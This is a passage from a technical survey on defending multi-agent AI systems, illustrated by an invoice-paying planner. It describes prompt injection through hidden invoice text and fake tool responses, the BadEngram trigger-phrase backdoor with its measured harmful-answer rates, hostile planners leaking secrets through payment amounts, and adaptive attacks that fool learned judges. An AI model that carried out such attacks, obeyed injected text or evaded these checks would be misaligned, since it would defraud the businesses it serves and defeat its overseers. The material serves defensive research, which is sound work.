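The experiment is small. Yocam and colleagues chose the attack cases themselves and ran the agents on one local model with half a billion parameters. The model's size has little effect on the blocking results, because fixed code decides what to block, but we can't tell from the tests how the defence would perform in a busy company. No configuration used a digest without a key, so the case for plain digests rests on the earlier reasoning about names and references.

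The guarantee also covers only channels that pass through the layer. If one agent rewords a decoded instruction and passes it to another by a side channel, the second agent's context looks clean, and nothing in it triggers the layer to block that agent's call.

The layer can also block legitimate work. It blocked one of three legitimate tasks, a payment that used an invoice number from a decoding tool. After the researchers added an audited step for clearing a specific value, all three tasks succeeded and the layer still blocked an attack from the same source. In the running example, every payment might need this step, because every supplier and amount comes from an invoice. The company would then depend heavily on whoever decides which values to clear.

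### Tags that cover only some channels

A tag check can also succeed on every message it covers while unchecked text reaches the same model by another route. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, first released in August 2026 and substantially corrected in October) calls the missing property channel completeness. Leong's defence gives every legitimate memory record an HMAC, and code outside the model discards any record without a valid one. An attacker who can't forge a memory record can still put the same instruction in a fake tool response, which the model reads alongside the verified records and the memory check never examines.

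The planner would have this weakness if the company tagged its stored supplier notes but let results from a web search tool into the same prompt unchecked. An attacker could then put the false account number in a search result instead of a note. Leong's remedy is to apply the admission check to every source of untrusted content.

Leong tested the memory check with 750 forged, altered, replayed or untagged records, and it rejected them all. The replayed records had valid tags, but the code rejected them because they were more than 300 seconds old or repeated a nonce. In a separate test, a record dated 600 seconds in the future passed because its age was negative, so Leong added a lower limit on age. Leong acknowledges that these tests show that the code follows its rules but don't measure its resistance to an attacker who adapts.

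Tagging every tool response on arrival wouldn't be enough either, because hostile text would also receive a valid tag. In 42 trials, a legitimate component had tagged an attacker's request to delete files from a folder where the system already had permission to delete them. The files were gone by the end of 31 of those trials. A tag can identify the tool that delivered a response, but the receiver still needs a rule for what text from that tool may influence.

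### Seven failures in the running example

The table below applies the three attachments to M2. In the first four rows, any adversary controls the queue but has no key. In the last three, the planner has its own key and has either come under an attacker's influence or received a false invoice. "Depends" means the answer changes with where the company keeps the reference value or the ledger.

| What goes wrong | Integrity check | Provenance digest | Keyed tag |
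|---|---|---|---|
| Accident: a flipped bit in the queue turns 120 dollars into 920 | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| Altered message: the queue changes S17 to S71 and keeps the old attachment | A cryptographic digest detects it; a checksum is unreliable | Detects it | Detects it |
| Replaced pair: the queue writes a new order and a new attachment | Depends | Depends | Detects it |
| Replay: the queue delivers the March order again in April | Misses it | Depends | Detects it only if the tag covers a sequence number or nonce that the receiver checks |
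| Substituted label: the planner supports its order with a genuine label from the payment rules | Misses it | Depends | Misses it |
| Omitted parent: the planner leaves an email off its list of sources | Misses it | Depends | Misses it |
| False statement: the invoice bills for goods that never arrived | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The accident row covers only damage that happens after the planner computes the attachment. If the planner misreads the invoice and writes 920 itself, all three values match. A checksum is enough for damage in the queue. FSU's *Message Authentication Codes and Cryptographic Hash Functions*, a set of lecture slides, recommends checksums for random faults only.

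When both the data and its digest are replaced, the check detects the change only if the reference digest reaches the payment component by a protected route. TUM's lecture slides *Network Security* (2013) suggest sending the digest by phone or letter, or publishing it on a trusted web server. The final value of a provenance digest needs the same protection.

In the replay row, protecting the reference digest doesn't help. A ledger of origins alone doesn't help either, because the order still comes from the same invoice. The ledger helps only if it also records that the company has paid the order and the payment component checks and updates that entry in one step.

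Detecting a substituted label or an omitted parent depends on who writes the ledger. If the planner lists its own sources, the digest will match the list even if the list is misleading. A mediating layer like the one in the October experiment can detect both problems if the email reached the planner through it. Records can also disappear between the layer and the ledger. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for keeping evidence about AI agents, numbers the entries for each monitored channel so that a missing one leaves a visible gap. The numbering can't reveal an email that arrived by an unmonitored channel.

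Moving the reference value or the ledger doesn't help with the false statement. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* that a valid signature on an MCP tool proves who published the exact code, but not what the code does. A supplier could likewise sign an invoice for goods it never sent, and every component could process it correctly and attach valid values to its own messages. To catch the error, the payment component would have to compare the invoice with other evidence, such as the warehouse's record of deliveries.

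## Admitting a learned output by what it contains

Integrity checks, provenance digests and keyed tags tie a message to something outside it, whether a reference value, a recorded history or a key. The payment component can also check what the order contains. If the supplier and amount in M2 match an approved invoice, it hardly matters whether an uncompromised planner, a hijacked planner or the queue wrote it.

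In admission by content, a component accepts an output if the output itself passes a check, whoever sent it. This suits learned models because nobody can predict how one will behave on every input. Ordinary code can often verify that a particular order from the planner is acceptable, even though it can't show that the planner is trustworthy.

### Two conditions for ignoring the sender

Write the check as V(*x*, *c*). Here *x* is the output and *c* is the trusted context, meaning everything else the check reads, such as the list of open invoices. Let P be the property the receiver needs, for example "this order pays an approved invoice that the company has not yet paid". The receiver can ignore the sender if two conditions hold:

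1. V accepts only outputs with the property. For every possible *x*, if V(*x*, *c*) accepts, then P holds.
2. The sender controls nothing that V reads except *x*. This covers both the context and V's own code.

The first condition covers every possible output, including the worst one an adversary could compute. Under the second, the adversary can only choose *x*. A successful check therefore supports P whoever sent the output, although a check that relies on cryptography can fail with negligible probability. Neither condition requires V to accept every good output. A check that rejects everything meets both, so developers have to measure usefulness separately.

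The second condition is easy to break by accident. If the payment component compares M2 with a copy of the invoice that the planner attached, the planner controls both sides of the comparison. If V checks a file on a shared disk and another program loads it later, the sender can swap the file in between.

Chang and Geng (2026), in *Mnemosyne*, build a system for AI-written workflows on this principle. Models and other programs can only propose changes, and a fixed program, the gate, checks each proposal against a set of rules and the current state. Its decision never depends on who made the proposal. Their main theorem is that the recorded state obeys the rules however incompetent or dishonest the proposers are. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that changes reach the record only through the gate. They tested that assumption for their code but did not prove it. The theorem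 covers only hazards that somebody wrote a rule for.

In one test, five kinds of proposer submitted valid and invalid changes. A version that let proposers write directly and one that let them approve their own work each recorded 35 invalid changes, while the gated version recorded none and still admitted the five valid ones. In trials with four language models, the gated version recorded no invalid changes from 80 proposals. Of the 40 proposals that models made mid-task, it admitted 24 and rejected 16. A better model would presumably have had more proposals admitted, but the record was valid even with these models.

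The context also has to be current at the moment of acceptance. A balance of 1,000 dollars covers either of two 700-dollar orders, but not both. V therefore has to read the balance and record the payment in one indivisible step. Chang and Geng tested this with 80 simultaneous proposals for a shared resource. Versions without proper ordering overbooked it, but the gate admitted only the 32 valid proposals.

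A hostile producer will pick whichever of the outputs V accepts suits it best, so the guarantee is only as good as the worst output V accepts. Checks differ mainly in how many outputs they accept and how bad the worst one is.

### Exact match with an approved digest

The strictest check accepts only outputs that somebody has already approved. The receiver keeps a list of SHA-256 digests, and V accepts a file if its digest is on the list. This works for things that people can review once and then freeze, such as model weights, the tool descriptions a model reads, or finished evaluation results. Second-preimage resistance prevents a hostile download server from finding a different file that passes.

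With *n* digests on the list, a hostile producer can deliver one of *n* files or nothing. If the company forgot to remove the digest of an old version with a known fault, the producer can still deliver that version. A match proves that the file was approved, so its safety depends on how well the reviewers checked it.

A system that finds files by their hashes may seem to perform this check automatically, but that depends on what it hashes. Nix, a system for installing software, gives each component a name that contains a hash. Dolstra (2005), in *Secure Sharing Between Untrusted Users in a Transparent Source/Binary Deployment Model*, compares two ways of computing it:

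```
by recipe:    H(source code, dependencies, build script, settings)
by content:   H(finished files)
```

An address computed from the recipe is available before anyone builds the component, so a computer can ask a server for a finished copy and save hours of building. But the computer can't recompute that address from the files it receives. The user has to trust that the server followed the recipe, because a dishonest server can return malware under the correct address. On a shared computer, Nix kept one copy under each address for everybody, so users also had to trust each other's choice of server.

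To check a component with a content address, the computer hashes the files it received and compares the result with the address. According to the Nix manual, a component moved between computers needs a signature from a trusted key only if it has a recipe address rather than a content address. Besides the files, the hash covers the component's name, its references to other components and the store directory, as listed in Nix's *Content-Addressing Store Objects*.

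Dolstra first had to solve a circular problem. Programs often contain the path of their own installation directory, so naming that directory by a hash of its contents would require a file to contain a hash of itself. Dolstra instead hashes the component with a placeholder wherever that name appears, then writes in the real name.

Content addresses don't remove the need to trust a builder. A user who wants Firefox still has to learn its content address, and a dishonest source could supply the address of malware instead. In the forum thread *What guarantees do signatures by binary caches give?*, one participant points out that Nix signs the recipe's address together with the hash of the output. That signature supports the link between the two, and anyone can check the files against the hash.

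The link needs no signature from a builder if the recipe's author knows the correct output in advance, as with a published source archive. Nix's *Content-addressing derivation outputs* describes recipes that state the expected hash, so that the build fails if the result differs. Twenty years after Dolstra's paper, Zakaria's *Demystifying Nix's Intensional Model* (2025) still called content addressing experimental for components whose output nobody knows beforehand.

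A store that files each model answer under a hash of the model's name, the prompt and the settings has the same weakness as recipe addresses. Anyone who can write to the store can file "pay S71" under the address of the question about supplier S17. A reader who recomputes the address will still get a match, because the hash doesn't include the answer.

### BadEngram and the signed manifest

The approved digests for model weights have to cover every file. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked models with a built-in memory, a large table of learned values that the model looks up using short runs of words. A small set of "fusion" parameters controls how those values enter the rest of the calculation. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 176 billion parameters, the researchers changed only the fusion parameters, 0.019% of the total.

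The changed model gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret trigger phrase:

| Harmful requests answered | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, with trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Changed model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Changed model, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Ordinary testing would probably have missed the change. On 100 harmless questions, the version trained on AdvBench answered 84% correctly, compared with 87% for the original. Comparing digests reveals the change without anyone guessing the trigger.

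Fogel and colleagues therefore supply a verifier. The publisher signs a manifest that lists the digest of every file in an approved version of the model. Before anything loads, the verifier checks the signature, recomputes the digests and rejects the model if any file is missing, extra or altered. If the memory is a separate download, the manifest also ties it to the right version of the model, which prevents an attacker from substituting a genuine memory file made for another version. In a test on the full Qwen model, the verifier accepted the original and rejected the attacked copy, identifying exactly the six groups of parameters the attack had changed. A verifier that hashed only the memory table would have accepted the attacked copy, because the attack did not change the table.

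Fogel and colleagues state that the verifier can't detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it, a compromise of the signing key or the build process, or a change to the parameters after the check. The file can come from any server, but the user still has to trust whoever wrote the manifest.

### Schemas and other permitted sets

V can describe a set of acceptable payment orders and test whether M2 belongs to it, since nobody can approve the digest of every future order.

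The loosest description in common use is a schema, which lists the required fields and the type of value each may hold. Schemas catch malformed messages, and model services can force an output to follow one. But matching a schema is weak evidence that an order is right, because an order to pay S71 has the same fields and types as an order to pay S17.

Chang and Geng give an everyday example. A father is due to land in Boston and collect Grandma on the way to Thanksgiving dinner. His flight is late, and a model writes a new schedule in which every field is valid. However, the schedule uses the off-peak driving time for a trip that now falls in rush hour, and it reassigns the drivers so that nobody collects Grandma. V needs the actual travel times to catch the first mistake and the list of earlier commitments to catch the second, but the schema includes neither.

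The same problem affects values that a model copies out of a document. *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that reads numbers from medical notes and passes them to a fixed calculator. The system checks types and units, but a model can still read the wrong number from the note and report it in the right format.

### The signed-template gate

A narrower set takes more work to write. In the design by Weng and colleagues, a staff member writes a template for each step of a task before it begins. A template names one tool, fixes some of its arguments and limits the others, for instance to a list of allowed values. The staff member's software then links the *k* templates into the signed hash chain mentioned earlier, starting from the last:

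```
block_k  =  T_k || 000...0
block_i  =  T_i || H(block_(i+1))       for i = k-1, ..., 1
head     =  H(block_1) || k || signature over both
```

The gate checks the signature once. At each step it hashes the next block, compares the result with the expected digest, and releases that block's template. A tool call goes ahead only if it satisfies the template. The gate checks some arguments more strictly than others. Account numbers must match byte for byte. Invoice items may be listed in any order, but the gate counts duplicates so that it doesn't treat two identical charges as one.

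Let *L* be the set of calls that satisfy at least one released template. Weng and colleagues prove that

```
Pr[the gate allows a call outside L]  <=  negligible
```

In the proof, an adversary has to forge the staff member's signature to introduce a new list of templates, and has to find a different block with the same digest to alter, insert or remove a template. Text outside the signed list, such as a hostile email, can influence what the model proposes, but the gate never takes a template from it. The proof therefore assumes that signatures can't be forged, that the hash is collision-resistant, and that untrusted text stays out of the signed list. The design also relies on staff keeping their keys safe and on the gate working correctly.

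The theorem doesn't restrict a hostile planner's choice inside *L*. Suppose that supplier codes run from S00 to S99, the company has approved 40 of them, orders are for 1 to 10,000 whole dollars, and there are 12 open invoices for different payments. A single step then leaves these possibilities:

| What the template permits | Payments open to a hostile planner |
|---|---|
| Any order that fits the schema | 1,000,000 |
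| Any approved supplier, any amount | 400,000 |
| Supplier S17, any amount | 10,000 |
| Supplier S17, up to 200 dollars | 200 |
| The supplier and amount of any open invoice | 12 |
| 120 dollars to supplier S17 | 1 |

Only the first row lets the planner pay S71 if the company has not approved it. The second row still permits a payment of 10,000 dollars to a supplier who is owed 120, which would benefit an attacker working with that supplier. With the last two rows, the planner can pay only debts that the company has recorded, although the invoice behind a debt may be false. In every row, the planner can also refuse to pay anyone.

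A hostile planner can also leak a secret to the supplier through its choice of payment amount. If it can choose among 200 amounts, each payment can pass log2(200), or about 7.6, bits of the secret.

These counts apply to one step. Ten steps that each permit any approved supplier would allow payments totaling 100,000 dollars, so the company also needs a limit on the total or a record of which invoices it has paid. The theorem on its own doesn't exclude a second payment under an earlier template, because that call is still in *L*. The gate prevents it with a separate rule that only the current template is active. The signature covers only a digest and a length, so the templates also need a date or serial number to prevent replay of the whole list.

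Weng and colleagues tested the gate on 85 financial cases in which the hidden instructions were to call the right tool with the wrong arguments, such as paying $500 to a stranger instead of $85 to a utility company. Without a defence, GPT-4o-mini made the attacker's call in every case and DeepSeek-Chat in 51.8%. The gate blocked all of the attacker's calls, as expected when the signed template fixes the arguments. GPT-5 Reasoning made the attacker's call in only 9.4% of cases without the gate, but mostly because it rarely acted. Of its 12 valid calls, 8 were the attacker's.

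On 30 office tasks without an attack, the gate reduced the number that an agent fully completed from five to four. When the researchers planted hostile files, the agent followed them in six tasks without the gate and in none with it. In another benchmark, attacks on GPT-4o-mini still succeeded in 8.3% of cases with the gate. Those attacks only needed the model to mention a certain hotel in its answer, which doesn't require a tool call, so the gate had nothing to check.

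The approach also requires people to know the steps in advance. That is reasonable for paying invoices, but Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended research and coding agents.

### Recomputing a stored vector

A receiver that can produce the output itself can recompute it and compare the result with what it received. In the memory design by Zou and Donz, each row holds a text and a vector, a list of numbers that a model reads in place of the text. If a producer could choose the two separately, it could store the correct account number in the text, where people would look, and a vector that steers the model towards another account.

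Their basic rule removes that choice. The system accepts a row only if

```
stored vector bytes  =  serialize(quantize(encode(canonical text)))
```

The encoder is a fixed neural network, and quantizing rounds its output to a fixed number format. The system compares the bytes themselves, not just their digests, so a hash collision wouldn't help an attacker. For any given text, exactly one vector passes. The design requires this check when the system writes a row, reads it, or reloads it after a failure. Changing the encoder requires a new version of the row.

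A match proves that the vector belongs to the text. The producer still chooses the text, which may be false. Zou and Donz stress that the rule doesn't show whether a model can use the vector well.

A receiver can fill in some fields more safely than it can check them. In the same design, a model proposes the content of a row and requests an operation such as an update. Ordinary code called the assembler then sets the owner, access rights, version number and authentication tag. Zou and Donz prove that changing only the proposal can't give these fields values that the fixed policy would not produce. They assume that the assembler computes each field from authenticated information, the current memory, fixed policy and validated content, and that the model can't forge the authentication. The proof is that the assembler copies none of these fields from an unrestricted part of the proposal.

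Real code may not meet that assumption. Zou and Donz point out that if the assembler copies a string chosen by the model into the owner field, the model controls the owner, regardless of how the field is documented. In the running example, the planner should provide only a supplier and an amount. Code outside the planner can add the sender, the sequence number and the time.

### Recomputing the output of a large model

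Exact comparison often fails for large language models because two honest runs can give different answers. Most services pick each word partly at random. Even without that randomness, the order of additions affects rounding. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference of that size can change which word is most likely, and the rest of the answer then follows from the new word. Some researchers try to control the hardware closely enough to reproduce every bit. The alternative is to accept any answer close enough to a new run.

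Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, tested how much such a check proves. The producer first publishes digests of its input, its output and the rule for comparing outputs, so it can't change them later. A challenger then runs the same step *k* times, measures the distance from the producer's output to each new one, and accepts if the median distance is at most a threshold τ. A small model computes the distance by turning each output into a vector and comparing the vectors' directions. Outputs about the same subject get a small distance.

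Alimoğlu chose τ = 0.608 using a Claude model's answers to one set of general-knowledge questions, then tested it on another set. This threshold accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. An answer to the wrong question is a very easy forgery to spot, however, so the result doesn't show how well the check would catch subtler ones.

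The check did much worse when the producer wrote a confident false answer to the right question. It accepted 26 of 29 such answers with one new run and 27 of 29 with five. One false answer reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles, yet its distance from a correct answer was only 0.115. Extra runs make the distance estimate more precise, which only makes acceptance more certain when the true distance is below the threshold.

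A stricter rule sets the threshold separately each time, from how much the new runs differ among themselves:

```
median distance to the new runs  <=  mean(D) + standard deviation(D)
```

*D* is the list of distances between pairs of new runs, so five runs give ten distances. With five runs, the new rule caught 19 of the 29 false answers and accepted all 15 honest ones. The best fixed threshold that also accepted all 15 caught only nine, and Alimoğlu could find that threshold only by looking at the results. With three runs, however, the new rule rejected 3 of the 15 honest answers. Fifteen honest trials are also too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 10% or more with five runs.

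The stricter rule caught 11 of 15 attempts by an attacker who knew the rule and tried to stay under its threshold. This was partly because the challenger makes the new runs only after the attacker has committed to an answer. When the attacker could skip questions that looked unpromising, the rule caught 6 of the remaining 10. The answer that reversed the two battles passed under both rules.

Alimoğlu notes that the check supports the claim that an output is consistent with what the model would produce, but does not prove that the producer ran the model. A producer can write the answer by hand, or use a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, and still pass if the answer is close enough. It can also run the real model many times and submit the answer it likes best.

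A tolerance based on meaning would be dangerous for payment orders, because "pay 120 dollars to S17" and "pay 120 dollars to S71" are close in meaning but pay different suppliers. Suppliers and amounts need exact comparison, and a tolerance makes sense only for free text.

Even perfect reproduction wouldn't detect the white text in the invoice. If the payment component reruns the planner on the same invoice, the planner reads the same hidden sentence and again produces an order to pay S71. The second condition fails because the sender of the invoice controls part of what V reads.

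### Proofs that travel with the output

Recomputing an output takes about as much work as producing it, but some outputs can carry a certificate that is much easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying 83 by 97, regardless of who found them or how.

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* applies this idea to programs from untrusted sources. The receiving computer publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. The producer sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The receiver works out from the program's instructions what the proof must show, then checks the proof step by step, without cryptography or consulting a third party. If an attacker alters the program in transit, the proof usually fails this check, and if it passes, the altered program also obeys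 the policy.

The producer can still send any program that obeys the policy, including one that reads only permitted memory but computes the wrong amount.

Proof checkers for mathematics work in a similar way. In Lean, the most common one for AI-written proofs, a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier results. The proof can be thousands of lines long and come from a model that nobody understands, because the kernel only has to check the proof.

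Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean. People had first translated the problems into Lean by hand.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the theorem as written in the file, so someone still has to check that this is the theorem they wanted. Suppose that the company asks a model to prove that a payment never exceeds the balance, and the model returns this:

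```
theorem within_balance (balance amount : Nat) :
    balance - amount ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _
```

The proof is correct, but it doesn't establish whether the company can afford the payment. `Nat` is Lean's type for whole numbers from zero up, and its subtraction stops at zero, so 100 − 120 is 0. The statement therefore holds for every balance and amount. The company needed a proof of `amount ≤ balance`, which isn't true in general, so the proof would have to use facts about this particular order.

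A statement can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other, or it can use a familiar word with an unusual definition. A reader can skip the details of the proof but has to check how the file defines the terms in the theorem. This takes expertise but is usually far less work than checking the proof.

The second condition applies here too, so the receiver should write the statement and its definitions in a file the producer can't edit, and accept only a proof of that statement. The receiver should also list the axioms the proof uses, since a producer could add the desired result as an axiom or leave a gap with the keyword `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning. A Lean file can run code while Lean processes it, so the receiver should process files from untrusted producers in an isolated environment and confirm the finished proof with a separate checker.

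### Valid reasoning from false premises

Most business questions depend on facts as well as logic. In CPUNeSy, a language model translates a document into facts, and an ordinary program derives the answer from them using fixed rules. For payments, it might work like this:

```
rule:       approved(i) and delivered(i)  ->  payable(i)
proposed:   approved(inv-88), delivered(inv-88)
derived:    payable(inv-88)
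```

The derivation is valid and easy to check, but the answer is still wrong if the goods never arrived. Li and colleagues warn that valid reasoning from an unsupported premise can be as convincing as a chain of reasoning that a model made up.

Li and colleagues let the model propose only facts that never appear as the conclusion of a rule, so it can't assert `payable(inv-88)` directly. They prove that the system can then reach such a conclusion only by applying a rule, whatever the model proposes. A hostile model can still assert `delivered(inv-88)`. To prevent this, the company could take delivery facts from the warehouse system instead of letting the model propose them.

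When facts must come from free text, CPUNeSy uses a model to check them against the source. In a test on contracts, the system answered only if two runs agreed. With DeepSeek, adding the source check removed a quarter of the wrong answers that had survived this requirement, but the system also answered fewer questions. The formal guarantee assumes that the source checker is sound, which Li and colleagues haven't established for the language models they used.

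### Why a learned judge is not a proof

Developers often use a second model as V, asking it whether an output looks correct or safe. Such a judge can check properties nobody knows how to write as code, but it doesn't meet the first condition, because it sometimes accepts bad outputs. It also reads the output as text, so a hostile planner can write an order containing an argument or hidden instruction aimed at the judge.

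A low error rate may not be enough protection against an adversary who can retry. If a judge wrongly accepts each bad order with 1% probability, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts passes is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. The same number of guesses against a 128-bit tag would have a negligible chance of success.

Real adversaries also adapt. Weng and colleagues used an automated search to find text that made models follow hidden instructions. Llama3-8B did what the attacker wanted in 3% of cases with ordinary attack text and in 84% with the optimised text. The model was acting as an agent rather than a judge, but the result shows that a low error rate on a fixed set of attacks may be weak evidence that a learned component will resist adaptive ones.

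Several judges can outvote an occasional slip, but not a mistake that they share. Li and colleagues prove a bound for majority votes among *k* runs of a model, which applies equally to a panel of judges that each give a yes or no:

```
β(1 - e^(-2k(1/2 - σ)²))  <=  error(k)  <=  β + e^(-2kδ²)
```

Here β is the share of questions on which the runs tend to make the same mistake. On those questions, each run gives the same wrong answer with probability at least 1 − σ, where σ is below one half. On all other questions, each run is right with probability at least 1/2 + δ. The bound assumes that the runs are otherwise independent. As *k* grows, both exponential terms shrink to zero and the error approaches β. If judges tend to make the same mistake on 5% of cases, extra votes can't bring the error much below 5%, and an attacker will look for those cases.

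Zou and Donz allow a learned validator in one version of their memory design, but specify that it "must not be described as a proof". The validator returns pass, fail or unknown, and the system stores a row only after a pass. A receipt records which version of the validator produced the result. This helps people trace mistakes later, but a receipt can be authentic even when the validator was wrong.

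A judge model is safest when it can only reject. For example, the payment component might first require an order to match an open invoice, then ask a judge model whether anything looks odd. A hostile planner that fools the judge still can't get through an order that the first check would have blocked, so it is limited to the same 12 payments.

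## What a compromised sender can and cannot forge

A check on an order's contents works no matter who wrote the order, but many messages have no such check. For those messages, the receiver's protection depends on what a compromised planner can forge. The keys the planner can access determine what it can forge.

### A steered planner, a stolen key and a stolen shared key

Suppose first that hidden text in an invoice has taken over the planner model, while ordinary code beside the model holds the signing key. The attacker can use the key without learning it, because the code signs whatever order the model writes, including an order to pay S71. The code fills in the sender, receiver, sequence number and time, so the attacker can't backdate an order or reuse a number. But the model can write the March order again in April. The code gives it a new number, so the order passes a replay check that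 would have stopped a copy of the original. If the model also lists its own sources, it can leave out the invoice or cite a source it never used. It can also write nothing, and supplier S17 goes unpaid. The attacker loses control once the company clears the hostile text from the planner's context and memory.

An attacker who copies the planner's private key can also sign orders on their own computer, with any date, number or purpose, and can continue after the company has cleaned up the planner. They still need a way to deliver the orders, such as write access to the queue. They can also use the key for anything else that receivers accept it for. If the supplier register accepts the planner's key for changes of bank details, the thief can redirect all future payments to S17, even if the planner model never had a reason to use the register. A separate key for each purpose would prevent this.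 A thief who has only the key can't stop the planner from sending its own orders.

A stolen shared key also lets the thief forge messages from other components. If the planner and the payment component share a key, a thief who steals it from either can forge messages in both directions. For example, a false report that a payment failed might lead the planner to order it again. If all ten components hold one group key, the thief only has to break into the least protected of them.

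| What the attacker attempts | Steers the planner, can't read its key | Has the planner's own signing key | Has the group key |
|---|---|---|---|
| False order in the planner's name | Yes, if the signing code accepts it | Yes | Yes |
| Invented or omitted parents | Yes, if the model lists them | Yes | Yes |
| False date or sequence number | No | Yes | Yes |
| Different orders to different receivers | Yes, unless the code sends them all the same text | Yes | Yes |
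| Replay of an old order | Only if the receiver doesn't check freshness | Unnecessary, since a new order works | Unnecessary, since a new order works |
| Silence from the planner | Yes | Only with control of the planner or queue | Only with control of the planner or queue |
| Message in the reader's name | No | No | Yes |
| Two orders with the same digest | No | No | No |
| Changed entry in a record whose digest an auditor holds | No | No | No |

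The last three rows rest on the assumptions that the signature scheme and hash function are sound, the reader has its own key, and the attacker can't alter the auditor's copy. A compromised planner can choose the text of two orders, but it would need to find a hash collision to give them the same digest. In the last row, a thief can sign altered records correctly, but the digest of those records won't match the auditor's copy.

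### Different orders to different receivers

Sending different valid messages to different receivers is called equivocation. Suppose the planner signs two orders, both numbered 318. It sends the payment component an order to pay S71 and the bookkeeping component an order to pay S17. Each component finds a valid signature and a number it hasn't seen before. The money goes to S71, but the books record a payment to S17.

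Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, studied this behaviour through a story about an army. A commander sends an order to several lieutenants, and any of these generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution has to meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the commander's order.

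"The Byzantine Generals Problem" first considers oral messages, which arrive unchanged. The receiver knows who sent each one directly and notices if one is missing, but a general can still lie about what another general said. A compromised component can do the same when keyed tags are shared only between pairs of components, because a tag identifies the immediate sender to the receiver but proves nothing to anyone else.

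With three generals, a single traitor is enough to defeat any procedure. Consider two situations:

| Traitor | Commander to lieutenant 1 | Commander to lieutenant 2 | Lieutenant 2 to lieutenant 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 2 | Attack | Attack | "The commander told me to retreat" |
| Commander | Attack | Retreat | "The commander told me to retreat" |

Lieutenant 1 receives the same two messages whether the traitor is lieutenant 2 or the commander, and so can't tell which it is. The second condition requires lieutenant 1 to attack if the traitor is lieutenant 2, so lieutenant 1 also attacks if the traitor is the commander. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 has to obey a direct order to retreat, whatever lieutenant 1 reports. A traitorous commander can therefore make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat, which breaks the first condition. More rounds of questions don't help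 if the traitor keeps to the same story. Lamport and colleagues caution that informal arguments like this one are often wrong in this field, and refer to an earlier paper for the rigorous proof.

The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some procedure let 3*m* generals cope with *m* traitors. Three generals could then use it by each simulating *m* generals. A single traitor among the three would control only *m* of the simulated generals, so the procedure would still work. But no procedure lets three generals cope with one traitor using oral messages, so coping with *m* traitors this way takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals.

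That number is also enough. With four generals and one traitor, the commander sends an order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant reports it to the other two, and each obeys the majority of the three values it has. If a lieutenant is the traitor, the loyal ones each hold two correct values and at most one false one. If the commander is the traitor and sends values *x*, *y* and *z*, all three lieutenants hold the same set and make the same choice, defaulting to retreat if there is no majority. For more traitors, the lieutenants repeat the procedure for every report. The procedure takes nine messages with four generals and one traitor, but 156 with seven generals and two traitors.

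### What signatures change

Suppose the generals now sign their orders, so that anyone can check a signature and nobody can forge a loyal general's. Each lieutenant forwards the commander's signed order to the other. A traitorous lieutenant 2 can no longer claim that the commander ordered a retreat, because he has no such order signed by the commander. If the commander is the traitor and sends contradictory orders, both lieutenants end up with both orders, each with his signature. They then know that he lied, and a fixed rule, such as retreating, leads them to the same action.

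Three generals can therefore cope with one traitor, and Lamport and colleagues prove that a longer version works for any number of traitors. In that version, each lieutenant who receives a new order adds a signature and passes it on, until *m* lieutenants have signed. If the commander is one of the *m* traitors, at most *m* − 1 lieutenants are traitors, so at least one of the *m* signers is loyal and has already made sure that the others have the order.

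The lieutenants still have to compare what they received, because each holds one order with a valid signature and would otherwise have no reason to doubt it. In the running example, the payment and bookkeeping components need to compare the number and body of each order before any money moves. The numbers matter because a planner may legitimately send many different orders, but two different bodies under the same number, such as 318, contradict each other.

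Anyone with the planner's public key can confirm that contradiction, but not who caused it. If a thief uses the planner's stolen key to sign one order numbered 318 and the planner signs another, the planner appears to have signed both. The company should therefore consider whether the key was stolen before it blames the planner's operator.

*Double-authentication-preventing signatures* (Poettering and Stebila, 2013) proposes a deterrent against signing conflicting messages. The scheme splits the signed value into a subject, such as "order 318", and a message. Anyone who sees signatures on two different messages for the same subject learns enough to sign as that signer. This may deter an owner who values the key, but a thief has little to lose. The deterrent also depends on someone seeing both signatures.

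Receivers need time to compare the orders they were sent, and the generals' procedure assumes they can detect a missing message. In *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation*, Clement, Junqueira and colleagues study networks that may delay messages for any length of time. Suppose the planner sends contradictory signed orders to the payment and bookkeeping components while the network delays all messages between those two. The payment component cannot tell whether bookkeeping is slow or has crashed, and bookkeeping has the same problem. If the system has to keep working when one component crashes, each must eventually act on its own order without hearing from the other, even though the orders conflict.

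In such networks, Clement and colleagues prove that coping with *f* compromised components takes at least 3*f* + 1 components in total, even with signatures. Trusted hardware that stops a component from equivocating doesn't lower this number by itself, because a relay can still misreport what it received. With both signatures and the hardware, 2*f* + 1 components are enough, so three could cope with one compromised member instead of four.

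A simpler option for a company that pays invoices is to hold every order until bookkeeping confirms that it has the same one. A crash in bookkeeping then stops all payments, but that is probably acceptable for supplier invoices, which are rarely urgent to the minute.

### Vectors of tags

A planner without a signature key can still address several receivers by attaching one keyed tag for each:

```
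order 318
HMAC(K_pay,   order)     for the payment component
HMAC(K_books, order)     for bookkeeping
HMAC(K_audit, order)     for the audit component
```

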